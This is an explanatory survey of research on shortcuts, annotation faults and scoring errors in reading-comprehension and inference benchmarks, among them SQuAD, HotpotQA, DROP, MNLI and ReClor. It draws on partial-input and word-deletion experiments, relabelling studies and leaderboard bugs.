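Some shortcuts in SQuAD use both the question and the passage. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara et al., 2018) gives an example about the 2014 theft of e-mails from Sony. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and the passage contains only one date, November 2014. BiDAF, a 2016 network, answered correctly when given the passage and only the word "When" from the question. The sentence with that date also shares the most words with the full question, so a model could have found it by word overlap even if the passage had contained other dates.

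The researchers tested for these two shortcuts in 12 datasets. One test gave the network only the first few words of each question. On SQuAD, where questions average about 12 words, BiDAF's F1 was 14.9% with the first word, 25.0% with two, 44.6% with four and 77.2% with the whole question. The other test checked whether the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question contained the answer. It did for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, and BiDAF scored 80.6% on those and 66.4% on the rest.

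A question counted as "hard" if the network scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions met both conditions, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2%.

This drop exaggerates the difference in difficulty because the sorting used the network's own mistakes. On MCTest, the dataset of short stories, the network got only 4.3% of the hard questions right, although guessing among four options gets 25%. The sorting had removed every question the network answered correctly from two words, including lucky guesses, and kept the ones it got wrong.

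Checking questions by hand gives better evidence. Sugawara and colleagues read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. Among the SQuAD questions they judged valid, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, while 23% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones required background knowledge. Hard questions were also more often faulty. In SQuAD, 13% of the hard sample was ambiguous, compared with 3% of the easy sample. In ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, 30% of the hard sample and 3% of the easy sample had no answer in the passage. Chen and colleagues had found the same problem in the CNN dataset. Sugawara and colleagues therefore do not recommend simply deleting the easy questions, which they think could introduce new biases.

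### Removing and shuffling words

Sugawara and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on ten datasets and altered the test passages in a dozen ways. The last column of the table gives the share of its original score that the model kept, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Change to the passage | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | RACE (accuracy) | Share kept, ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 68.8 | 100 |
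| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8 | 95.4 |
| Function words removed | 80.7 | 62.0 | 89.2 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7 | 78.5 |
| Only the sentence most like the question | 68.5 | 52.1 | 69.6 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| Words replaced by codes (question too) | 61.2 | 26.1 | 47.4 |

Most of the questions that BERT could answer evidently did not depend on function words (such as "the", "of" and "not") or on the order of the sentences. When shuffling the words in SQuAD, the researchers had to keep the accepted answer in one piece, so they cut the text into blocks of the answer's length and shuffled those. This made the shuffling less thorough, because if the answer was three words long, other three-word phrases survived too.

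In the most revealing experiment for SQuAD, the researchers replaced every word with a part of speech and a number, so that "the Virgin Mary" became "@other0 @noun7 @noun8" in both the question and the passage, and trained BERT on the result. The codes removed the meaning of every word but still showed which words the question and passage shared, and that was enough for BERT to reach an F1 of 61.2%. On RACE, the same treatment reduced accuracy to 26.1%, about chance, because the answer options often use words that are not in the passage.

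For RACE, the researchers took 20 questions that BERT had answered correctly, shuffled all the words of each passage, and judged whether a person could still find grounds for the answer. A person could for 30% of the questions, while BERT was right on 75%. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that RACE has a different weakness, which is that BERT can use patterns in the answer options that people don't notice. With no passage at all, BERT scored 41.0%.

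That last figure also shows a problem with the averages in the table. It is 60% of BERT's original score on RACE, but guessing alone would score 25%. BERT originally beat guessing by 43.8 points, and it kept 16 of them, or 37%. Averages that include multiple-choice datasets therefore make models look less dependent on the passage than they are.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, tested a smaller BERT on five datasets, three of which got their questions from different sources than SQuAD did. Trivia fans wrote the questions in TriviaQA, people typed the questions in Natural Questions into Google, and the questions in QuAC come from conversations in which people ask each other about a Wikipedia article. The table gives F1 scores.

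| Dataset | Full text | Sentences shuffled | First half of question | First word | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 |

The answer-type shortcut also works on Natural Questions, whose questions come from real searches. BERT kept two thirds of its score when given only the first word of each question. Sen and Saffari also wrote a simple program that returned the first person in the passage for "who" questions, the first date for "when" questions and so on, and it scored 35.9%.

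Removing the last remaining word of a question raises scores on SQuAD 2.0 only because the benchmark gives credit for correctly replying that there is no answer. About half of its test questions have no answer in the passage, and a model given an empty question tends to reply that there is none. The larger BERT that Sugawara and colleagues tested gave that reply every time and scored 50.1%.

Sen and Saffari also trained BERT on data in which they had replaced a share of the answers with random phrases from the same passage, then tested it on questions that had an answer. With half of the training answers wrong, the score on SQuAD 2.0 fell only from 78.5% to 73.9%, and with 90% wrong it was still 32.1%. They conclude that some test questions are trivial. However, a tenth of the SQuAD answers is still several thousand correct examples, and since the wrong answers were random, only the correct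 ones formed a consistent pattern to learn. On TriviaQA, which has a training set of similar size, the score fell to zero, so SQuAD's questions are easier to learn, but this doesn't mean that a model can answer them without reading.

### Large language models without nouns

All of these models had trained on the dataset they were tested on, and could have learned its shortcuts there. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) repeated the experiments with eight large language models, prompted without fine-tuning. It tested them on natural language inference, a task closely related to reading comprehension. The model has to check a statement against a text, but it doesn't have to find an answer, and the text may be a single sentence.

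Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and they often used words such as "not" and "never" when they needed a contradiction. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses gets 54.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. ANLI has fewer such cues because people wrote its hypotheses to try to fool strong models.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun and measured how much of its above-chance performance each model retained:

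*R* = 100 × (perturbed score − chance) / (clean score − chance).

The clean score is the one on the original text and the perturbed score is the one on the altered text. An *R* of 100 means no loss and an *R* of 0 means a fall to the level of guessing. For example, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, has a clean score of 87.8% and an *R* of 72. It beats chance by 87.8 − 33.3 = 54.5 points and keeps 72% of that, or 39.2 points, so without nouns it scores about 72.5%. (The measured score was 72.8%, and the difference is rounding.)

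| System | MNLI, clean | MNLI, *R* without nouns | ANLI, clean | ANLI, *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
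| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. Of the two OLMo models, which learned from the same data, the larger kept almost the same share as the smaller on MNLI and slightly more on ANLI.

Deleting words also biases a language model towards one answer. When nouns were removed from the text, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI items. Where the researchers could see a model's score for each possible answer, they corrected for this bias by subtracting that answer's average score over all items. The correction raised DeepSeek's *R* on MNLI from 22 to 49. They could not apply it to Mistral or Grok, whose figures may therefore be too low.

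Grok 4.7, the only model tested that reasons before it answers, did not follow the pattern. With the full text, it did better on ANLI than on MNLI, and without nouns it kept nearly the same share on both. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system kept at least twice as much on MNLI, but by their own figures Mistral did not. The Grok result comes from one model and 400 items per task, so sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by more than ten points either way. That is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning models in general rely less on MNLI's cues.

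MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have kept their scores because they had memorised the test. To check, the researchers searched the OLMo family's public training data and made 80 comparisons between items whose premise appeared there and items whose premise did not. Only seven comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. This check finds only exact copies, so the researchers also wrote new items.

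The 368 new items use sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses. They imitated MNLI's style for 168 items and avoided its known cues for 148. The other 52 items pair old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended answer.

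None of the eight models can have memorised these items, yet without nouns all eight kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). The researchers then deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never". The advantage reversed in the seven models they tested this way, which kept 42% to 59% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the others. This is strong evidence for shortcuts, because the advantage disappeared along with the words that carry the cues. However, the evidence is limited because most items had only one human label and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. Grok also followed the pattern without nouns, keeping 50% and 42%, which is another reason to doubt that it is an exception.

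A model can also answer a question without the text if it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages with each question. Without the evidence, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always choosing the more common answer, so the wording gave few clues, and the models presumably knew the biology. To deal with this problem in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) discarded the questions a model could answer without the passage, then measured its reading on the rest.

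### Whether models ignore the text when they have it

If a model answers a question correctly without the text, the question is a weak test of reading comprehension. This doesn't show that the model ignores the text when it has it, just as a student who could guess an answer from the options may still read the passage.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models rely on the hypothesis alone in SNLI, an older dataset similar to MNLI. RoBERTa scored 91% when given both sentences and 70% when given only the hypothesis. The researchers chose 300 items that simple models could label correctly and rewrote each premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis reads "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the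 hypothesis. In the new one she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

RoBERTa, which had been trained on the full SNLI items, labeled about 73% of the rewritten items correctly, so it was mostly using the premise. Its accuracy was only 42% when the correct label changed from "neither" to "follows", although the paper describes its accuracy as consistently above 70%.

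Reliance on cues also varies between datasets. Elazar and colleagues replaced the premise or passage with a random one and counted how often a model changed its answer, which it should nearly always do. Twelve fine-tuned models changed 97.6% to 99.5% of their answers on SQuAD 2.0 but only 46.9% to 81.8% on MNLI. So on MNLI, models often kept an answer that the hypothesis suggested, whatever the premise was.

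The SQuAD 2.0 models clearly depended on the passage, but they may have only matched its words with those in the question. A random passage shares few words with the question, so swapping one in will change the output of even a model that only matches words. The same model could still fail Jia and Liang's test, in which the misleading sentence repeats most of the question.

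## SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP before and after relabelling

In SQuAD 1.1, the passage always contained the answer, one sentence was usually enough to find it, and the answer was always a phrase copied from the passage. Between June 2018 and March 2019, three research groups each published a dataset that removed one of these simplifications. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, HotpotQA requires facts from two articles, and DROP requires counting and arithmetic. The table gives the F1 scores from the papers that introduced the three datasets.

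| Dataset | Questions | Best system | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 151,054 | 66.3 | 89.5 |
| HotpotQA | 112,779 | 59.0 | 91.4 |
| DROP | 96,567 | 47.0 | 96.4 |

### Questions without an answer

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that distracting sentences misled models because every SQuAD question was guaranteed to have an answer in its paragraph. They therefore paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that SQuAD's paragraphs do not answer.

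Each new question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law lists a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't give the treaty's name, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

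Because about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer, a program that never answers scores 48.9%. The best model in the paper scored 66.3%, less than halfway from that baseline to the human score. The same type of model had scored 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1.

Much of the difficulty came from having people write the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues also used software to generate unanswerable questions by swapping names, numbers and antonyms into existing ones. The best model reached an F1 of 89.6% when trained and tested on those, compared with 67.6% on the development questions that people had written. For both models and people, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer that the question writer had planted.

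Models still closed the gap with people in nine months. On Stanford's leaderboard, Microsoft's nlnet scored 77.1% in September 2018 and a single BERT model scored 83.1% in November. On 20 March 2019, an ensemble based on BERT scored 89.47%, against 89.45% for people, a lead equivalent to about two questions. By June 2021 the top score was 93.2%.

### Questions that join two articles

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paired Wikipedia articles in which the opening paragraph of one linked to the other. Crowdworkers saw both opening paragraphs and wrote questions that required both to answer. One example is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must learn from one paragraph that this is Thom Yorke and find his date of birth in the other. Yang, Qi and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity. Other questions compare two similar things, such as "Are Iron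 Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

The HotpotQA researchers tried to keep easy questions out of the test set. They set aside 18,089 questions from writers whose questions could mostly be answered from a single paragraph. They then ran a baseline model on the rest and moved the 60% that it answered correctly and confidently into the training set. The test questions came from the remainder.

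In the main version of the test, the system gets ten paragraphs. Two are the ones the question writer saw, and eight are distractors that a search program picked because they share words with the question. The baseline scored 59.0% on this version and 34.4% on a harder one, in which the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The human score of 91.4% is generous, because the answer counted as the human attempt came from the person who wrote the question.

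Yang and colleagues read 100 of HotpotQA's development and test questions and judged that 6% could be answered from one paragraph. Two other groups soon showed that this estimate was far too low.

### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a version of BERT that processes the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces its best answer and a score for "the answer isn't here". Its final answer comes from the paragraph where that score is lowest. The model therefore can't use the name "Thom Yorke" from one paragraph when it processes another.

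The model scored 67.1% on HotpotQA's development questions. The best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.8% on the test questions, and HotpotQA's own baseline, which reads all the paragraphs together, scored 58.3% on the development questions.

For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to find the paragraph on the reserve, learn that the animal is the bonobo, and then find "pygmy chimpanzee" in the paragraph on bonobos. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can skip the paragraph on the reserve.

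People can also often answer HotpotQA's bridge questions without one of the two paragraphs they are meant to need. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 of these questions with all ten paragraphs, and the students scored 87.4%. A different group, who saw the distractors and the paragraph with the answer but not the other necessary paragraph, scored 82.1%. The weakness therefore lies in the questions and the distractors, and isn't peculiar to BERT.

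The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needed:

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One paragraph is enough because part of the question is superfluous | 26% |
| Simple question about one paragraph | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | 4% |

The bonobo question belongs in the second row. The example in the third row is a question about the founder of the company Kaiser Ventures, described as an American industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had only one founder, so the reader can ignore that description. It is debatable whether this makes it a one-step question, since a careful reader might still want to check the description. Even without this row, 43% of the bridge questions needed only one paragraph.

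Comparison questions were harder for the model. It scored 54.5% on those that rules had classed as needing both paragraphs. Min and colleagues describe this score as near chance because most such questions have two possible answers.

In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, and then picked one. On HotpotQA, it picked a sentence that contained the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The reader is supposed to learn first that the company is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence about the Group's head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that this step is unnecessary. The 57.2% somewhat overstates how many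 questions the model could answer, because a sentence may contain several possible answers.

Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs as wrong options. A network given only the question and the options got 68.0% right, and one also given the paragraphs got 70.0%. The random names were presumably easy to rule out, but the result shows how much easier a change of format can make a dataset.

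An obvious remedy is to choose better distractors. Min and colleagues used their one-paragraph model to select the eight paragraphs it scored as most likely to contain the answer from 50 candidates. In a stricter version, the candidates also had to be about the same type of thing as the original paragraphs, such as a person.

| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on misleading distractors |
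|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Misleading | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Misleading and of the same type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

The new distractors lowered the model's score by 20 points or more, but retraining recovered most of the loss. The retrained model still processed one paragraph at a time, so the harder test did not require combining facts from different paragraphs either.

On the version that covers all of Wikipedia, the one-paragraph model scored only 38.4%, but most of that drop came from the search program, which often failed to find the right paragraphs. With 500 paragraphs from the search, the model scored 39.1%. When Min and colleagues added the two necessary paragraphs to the 500, it scored 53.1%, still without joining any facts.

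### Counting and arithmetic

For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) looked for Wikipedia passages with many numbers and found them especially in history articles and reports of American football games. BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, tried to answer each question as crowdworkers wrote it, and the workers could submit only those it got wrong. One game report mentions a field goal by Matt Prater and three by John Kasay, and BiDAF incorrectly answered Prater to the question "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?"

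On DROP, BERT scored 32.7% F1. The researchers answered 560 of the test questions and scored 96.4%. DROP's F1 is stricter than SQuAD's because an answer with the wrong number scores zero, even if its other words match the reference answer.

Much of this first gap came from the form of the answers. BERT, as set up for SQuAD, can only select a phrase from the passage, and for 45% of the training questions no such phrase was correct. Its F1 on the development questions was 70.1% when the answer was a single phrase and 14.8% when it was a number, and numbers made up 62% of the answers. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well BERT understood the passages.

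Dua and colleagues therefore extended QANet, another network designed for SQuAD, to do arithmetic. The extended network assigns each number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, then adds up the signed numbers. For example, one passage states that James Douglas had married by 1543 and succeeded to his father-in-law's title in 1553, and the question asks how many years passed between the two events. The network should assign a plus to 1553, a minus to 1543 and a zero to every other number, which gives 10. This component alone raised the network's F1 from 28.4% to 43.0%. Two more components, one for counting up to nine and one for copying phrases from the question, raised it to 47.0%.

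Here, a harder dataset clearly led researchers to a new design. The design may not have mattered in the long run, since later language models can write out a calculation in ordinary text without a special component.

### Correct numbers marked wrong

In 2023 most of the models on a public ranking scored below 10% on DROP, largely because of how their answers were marked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had just added the dataset to the ranking. Few of the models that did well on the other tests did well on DROP, though they should have. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an investigation found two faults in the code.

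The first concerned how the code compares numbers. It converts them to a standard form, so an accepted answer of "10" becomes "10.0". It should do the same to the model's answer, but it separates words only at spaces, hyphens and a few other marks, not at line breaks. Many models wrote "10", started a new line and generated another passage. The code treated the 10, the line break and the next word as one item, did not recognise it as a number, and so left the "10" unconverted. Since "10" does not match "10.0", the model received no credit for a correct answer.

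The code also cut off every answer at the first full stop. That turned 12.25 into 12, and none of the five models examined got a single decimal answer right. Cutting at the full stop also lowered the F1 of good models, which tended to copy the prompt's layout and continue with a new passage. The answer had no full stop after it, so the code kept everything up to the first one in the invented passage and scored the extra words as part of the answer.

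Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples to get correct scores. The last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP, so the company removed the dataset until someone wrote a better scoring program. The existing scoring code had closely followed DROP's official version. The number problem had presumably gone unnoticed because systems in 2019 returned only an answer, with no text after it.

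Low scores on a new test can easily make it seem harder than it is. Hugging Face found the fault because it could compare the scores with the same models' results on other tests, and the makers of a new dataset often don't have such results.

### Relabelling 250 questions from each

The answer keys have faults too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from 15 older benchmarks, including 250 questions from each of these three. They gave every question to several leading language models and read each one that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or badly constructed. For the questions they kept, they also added accepted answers, so that "Salma Hayek" would count as well as "Salma Hayek Pinault".

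| | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions removed | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Answer keys corrected | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions left | 184 | 164 | 209 |
| Average errors per model, before | about 26 | 56.2 | about 29 |
| Average errors per model, after | 2.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Share of errors due to the benchmark | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The last row shows the percentage drop in the average number of errors. On SQuAD 2.0, for instance, the average fell 82%, from 56.2 to 9.9. The two "before" figures marked "about" follow from the other two rows.

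Some of the wrong answer keys are plain mistakes. One DROP question asks how many days passed between a battle on 29 September and executions on 10 October, and the answer key had 12 instead of 11. A HotpotQA question asks in which river a large African bovine bathes in the Mwabvi reserve, and the answer key had "Buffalo", which is the animal and not the river.

Plain mistakes were rare, though, with only 16 corrected keys in 750 questions. Most of the removed questions had too many reasonable answers to list. For example, "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?" is a good question, but it doesn't suit a test that compares a reply with a short list of accepted answers. Some of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also make no sense. A crowdworker produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing one word of an older question.

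This explains why the datasets' creators had found far fewer problems. Rajpurkar and colleagues had checked 100 of the questions they had labelled unanswerable and found that seven were answerable, while Yang and colleagues had judged 2% of the HotpotQA questions unanswerable. They were looking for questions whose answer was missing or wrongly marked as missing. Vendrow and colleagues wanted tests on which a perfect reader would score 100%, so they also had to remove questions with several good answers.

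The SQuAD 2.0 figures also cast doubt on earlier systems' victory over people. Large language models from 2024 and early 2025 made an average of 56.2 errors on 250 questions, an accuracy of 77.5%. Fine-tuned systems had reached an exact match of 90.9% on the leaderboard in 2021, even though the leaderboard accepts only listed wordings, while Vendrow and colleagues used a language model to accept equivalent ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups of systems answered different samples. But as on SQuAD 1.1, part of the fine-tuned systems' lead probably came from familiarity with the answer key, which they could learn from 130,319 training examples. On the cleaned questions, the newer models averaged 94%.

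The number of faults is a lower bound because Vendrow and colleagues reviewed only questions that at least one model answered differently from the key. They would miss an ambiguous question if every model chose the same reading as the key. They would also miss a wrong key if every model gave that same wrong answer, which could happen if the models had all seen the published key in their training data.

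The method also favours the models somewhat. The researchers could remove a question as ambiguous only if a model had missed it, and each borderline removal turned a model error into a benchmark error. The figures of 77% to 91% are therefore best read as one careful group's judgement. A stricter group would have blamed the models for more of the errors, although even a much stricter one would probably have attributed a large share to the benchmarks.

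### The errors that remained

Vendrow and colleagues checked by hand every remaining error of 24 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | HotpotQA (184) | SQuAD 2.0 (164) | DROP (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort (OpenAI) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (Anthropic) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (OpenAI) | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (OpenAI) | 2 | 35 | 3 |
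| Mistral Small | 10 | 21 | 25 |

By the end of 2024, the best model had no measurable room left to improve on HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA's questions had stopped being hard in the way intended long before that, if the one-paragraph experiments are right, and a perfect score on them does not show that o1 can reliably combine facts from two texts.

SQuAD 2.0 was the only one of the three on which every model still made errors. Twenty of the 24 models, including o1, failed a question about a passage on construction work. The passage explains that contractors have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" The models answered "utility lines", but digging causes the damage that marking prevents. Vendrow and colleagues count this as a genuine failure, which it is if the task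 is to notice a false premise, but many people would assume that the questioner had left out a step and would give the same answer. Some of the remaining errors on SQuAD 2.0 may come more from overlooking clumsy wording than from an inability to read.

The failure found through DROP is harder to excuse. One question was "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Nine models chose the blockade, even though several of them had just correctly written that it came first.

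To test whether this was a fluke, the researchers had GPT-4o write 50 short historical texts, each with two events in a clear order. They asked which event happened second, then repeated the question with the events swapped, for a total of 100 questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. Guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time, so these models must have known the order and then given the wrong event. Many other models were wrong at least a quarter of the time. The typical model had an error rate of about 3% on the cleaned DROP questions, which would have given a developer no reason to suspect this weakness.

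### Whether to retire a test at 95%

Vendrow and colleagues blame such hidden failures on the way researchers retire their tests. Once models reach 90% to 95% accuracy, researchers usually assume that the remaining errors come from bad questions and move on to a harder test. Developers then have little reason to find out which errors were real. In medicine, finance or law, where one wrong answer can do serious harm, a model that fails on a few per cent of simple questions may be unusable. Vendrow and colleagues propose keeping cleaned versions of old tests in use until models make no errors at all.

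Hugging Face instead replaced the old tests in its ranking with new ones. The title of its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives the reason. *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes the new tests as harder and more difficult to game, and adds that the new ranking looked very different from the old one.

SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP can no longer rank the best models, even after cleaning. In Vendrow and colleagues' results, four of the five best models overall made no errors on the cleaned HotpotQA questions, and the other made one. With samples this small, even a perfect score is weak evidence of reliability. A model that gets one question in a hundred wrong would answer all 209 cleaned DROP questions correctly about 12% of the time.

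The case for keeping these benchmarks as a check on errors is stronger. Without the relabelling, nobody could have known that about ten of a typical model's 56 apparent errors on SQuAD 2.0 were real, or that some models got one type of DROP question wrong almost every time. A harder test would not have revealed this, because a model may fail a hard question for many reasons.

The argument about incentives is less convincing. More capable models made fewer errors in Vendrow and colleagues' results, although they write that making models larger does not seem to close the gap between what models can do at best and what they do reliably. OpenAI's o1 made no errors on two of the three reading tests, after researchers had largely turned to harder ones. The newest model in the study dates from January 2025, so the error counts don't show how reliable the models of late 2026 are.

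The faults in the questions still matter because researchers still use the original versions. *KGCaRe* (2026) presents a system that answers complex questions by building a network of facts from documents, and tests it on 500 questions from HotpotQA's original development set. Vendrow and colleagues drew their sample from the same set of 7,405 questions and removed 26% of the sample. At that rate, they would have removed about 130 of the 500.

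## ReClor and reading questions from graduate admission exams

Crowdworkers wrote the questions in SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and DROP, and many of those questions were easier or vaguer than the researchers had intended. For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) instead used questions written by professional examiners. They wrote that pre-trained models had nearly saturated the popular datasets, so it was "time to introduce more challenging datasets". *ReClor* tests logical reasoning, meaning the ability to analyse and criticise arguments in ordinary language. By an earlier count, only 1.2% of SQuAD questions required it.

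### Questions from the LSAT and GMAT

Yu and colleagues collected 6,138 questions from websites and books. About 91% come from past papers of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), and the rest from practice papers. Each question originally had five options. The researchers deleted one wrong option at random to stay within fair-use law, and shuffled the rest. They used 4,638 questions for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for testing. ReClor's passages average 74 words, compared with 322 in RACE, but its answer options are about four times as long.

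The test questions fall into 17 types, including one for questions that fit no other type. The most common questions ask for a flaw in an argument (11.7%), an assumption it needs (11.4%), or a fact that would weaken it (11.3%) or strengthen it (9.4%). Less common questions ask what two speakers disagree about, or which option has the same structure as the passage.

Another 8.4% of ReClor's questions ask the reader to explain a puzzling situation. In one example, some places let drivers choose whether to use headlights when visibility is good. Drivers there who always use them have fewer collisions than drivers who use them only when visibility is poor. Yet making headlights compulsory at all times does not reduce the number of collisions. The reader must choose the option that best resolves the discrepancy.

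- **A.** Where headlights are optional, one driver in four uses them in good daytime weather.
- **B.** Where the law leaves the choice to drivers, the ones who turn their headlights on are all very careful people.
- **C.** The places that make headlights compulsory are those with frequent poor visibility by day.
- **D.** The law is not especially hard to enforce.

The answer is B. Careful drivers have fewer collisions because they are careful, and a law can make careless drivers switch on their headlights without making them careful. Option A gives the number of drivers who use headlights but no reason for the law to fail. D makes the result harder to explain, because it rules out the possibility that drivers ignore the law. C explains only why the law would change little in bad weather, when most drivers would have their headlights on anyway. The law also applies on clear days, when it should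 still prevent some collisions if headlights keep drivers safe.

All four options mention headlights, so matching words with the passage doesn't help. But the question tests more than logic, because the reader has to supply the fact that careful drivers crash less.

### Sorting the test into EASY and HARD

Yu and colleagues expected even expert-written options to contain accidental clues. Right options in the training set were slightly longer than wrong ones, for instance, at 23.1 words against 21.8. They therefore used a partial-input test to divide the 1,000 test questions in two:

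1. They took five pre-trained models: GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.
2. They trained each model on the answer options alone, without the passage or the question. They did this four times per model, each time with a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training.
3. For each model, they listed the test questions that it answered correctly in all four runs.
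4. They combined the five lists. Every question on at least one list became EASY, and the rest became HARD.

If *C*(*m*, *s*) is the set of questions that model *m* answers correctly with seed *s*, then

EASY = ⋃ₘ [*C*(*m*, 1) ∩ *C*(*m*, 2) ∩ *C*(*m*, 3) ∩ *C*(*m*, 4)].

The lists had between 200 and 245 questions each. Together they covered 440, which left 560 HARD questions.

The four runs were meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options answers a question correctly in all four runs with probability 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, about four questions in 1,000. Five such models would add at most about 20 questions to EASY.

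The models' average scores fit this reasoning. Given only the options, each model averaged about 42% or 43% on the test. Suppose a model can identify *x* answers from clues and guesses the rest. Then *x* + 0.25 × (1,000 − *x*) = 420, so *x* is about 227, close to the length of the lists.

### Human level at publication

The table shows accuracy on the test questions. RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large are the larger versions of two of the models used for sorting.

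| Reader | All | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| GPT | 45.4 | 73.0 | 23.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| XLNet-large, trained on RACE first | 62.4 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE first | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
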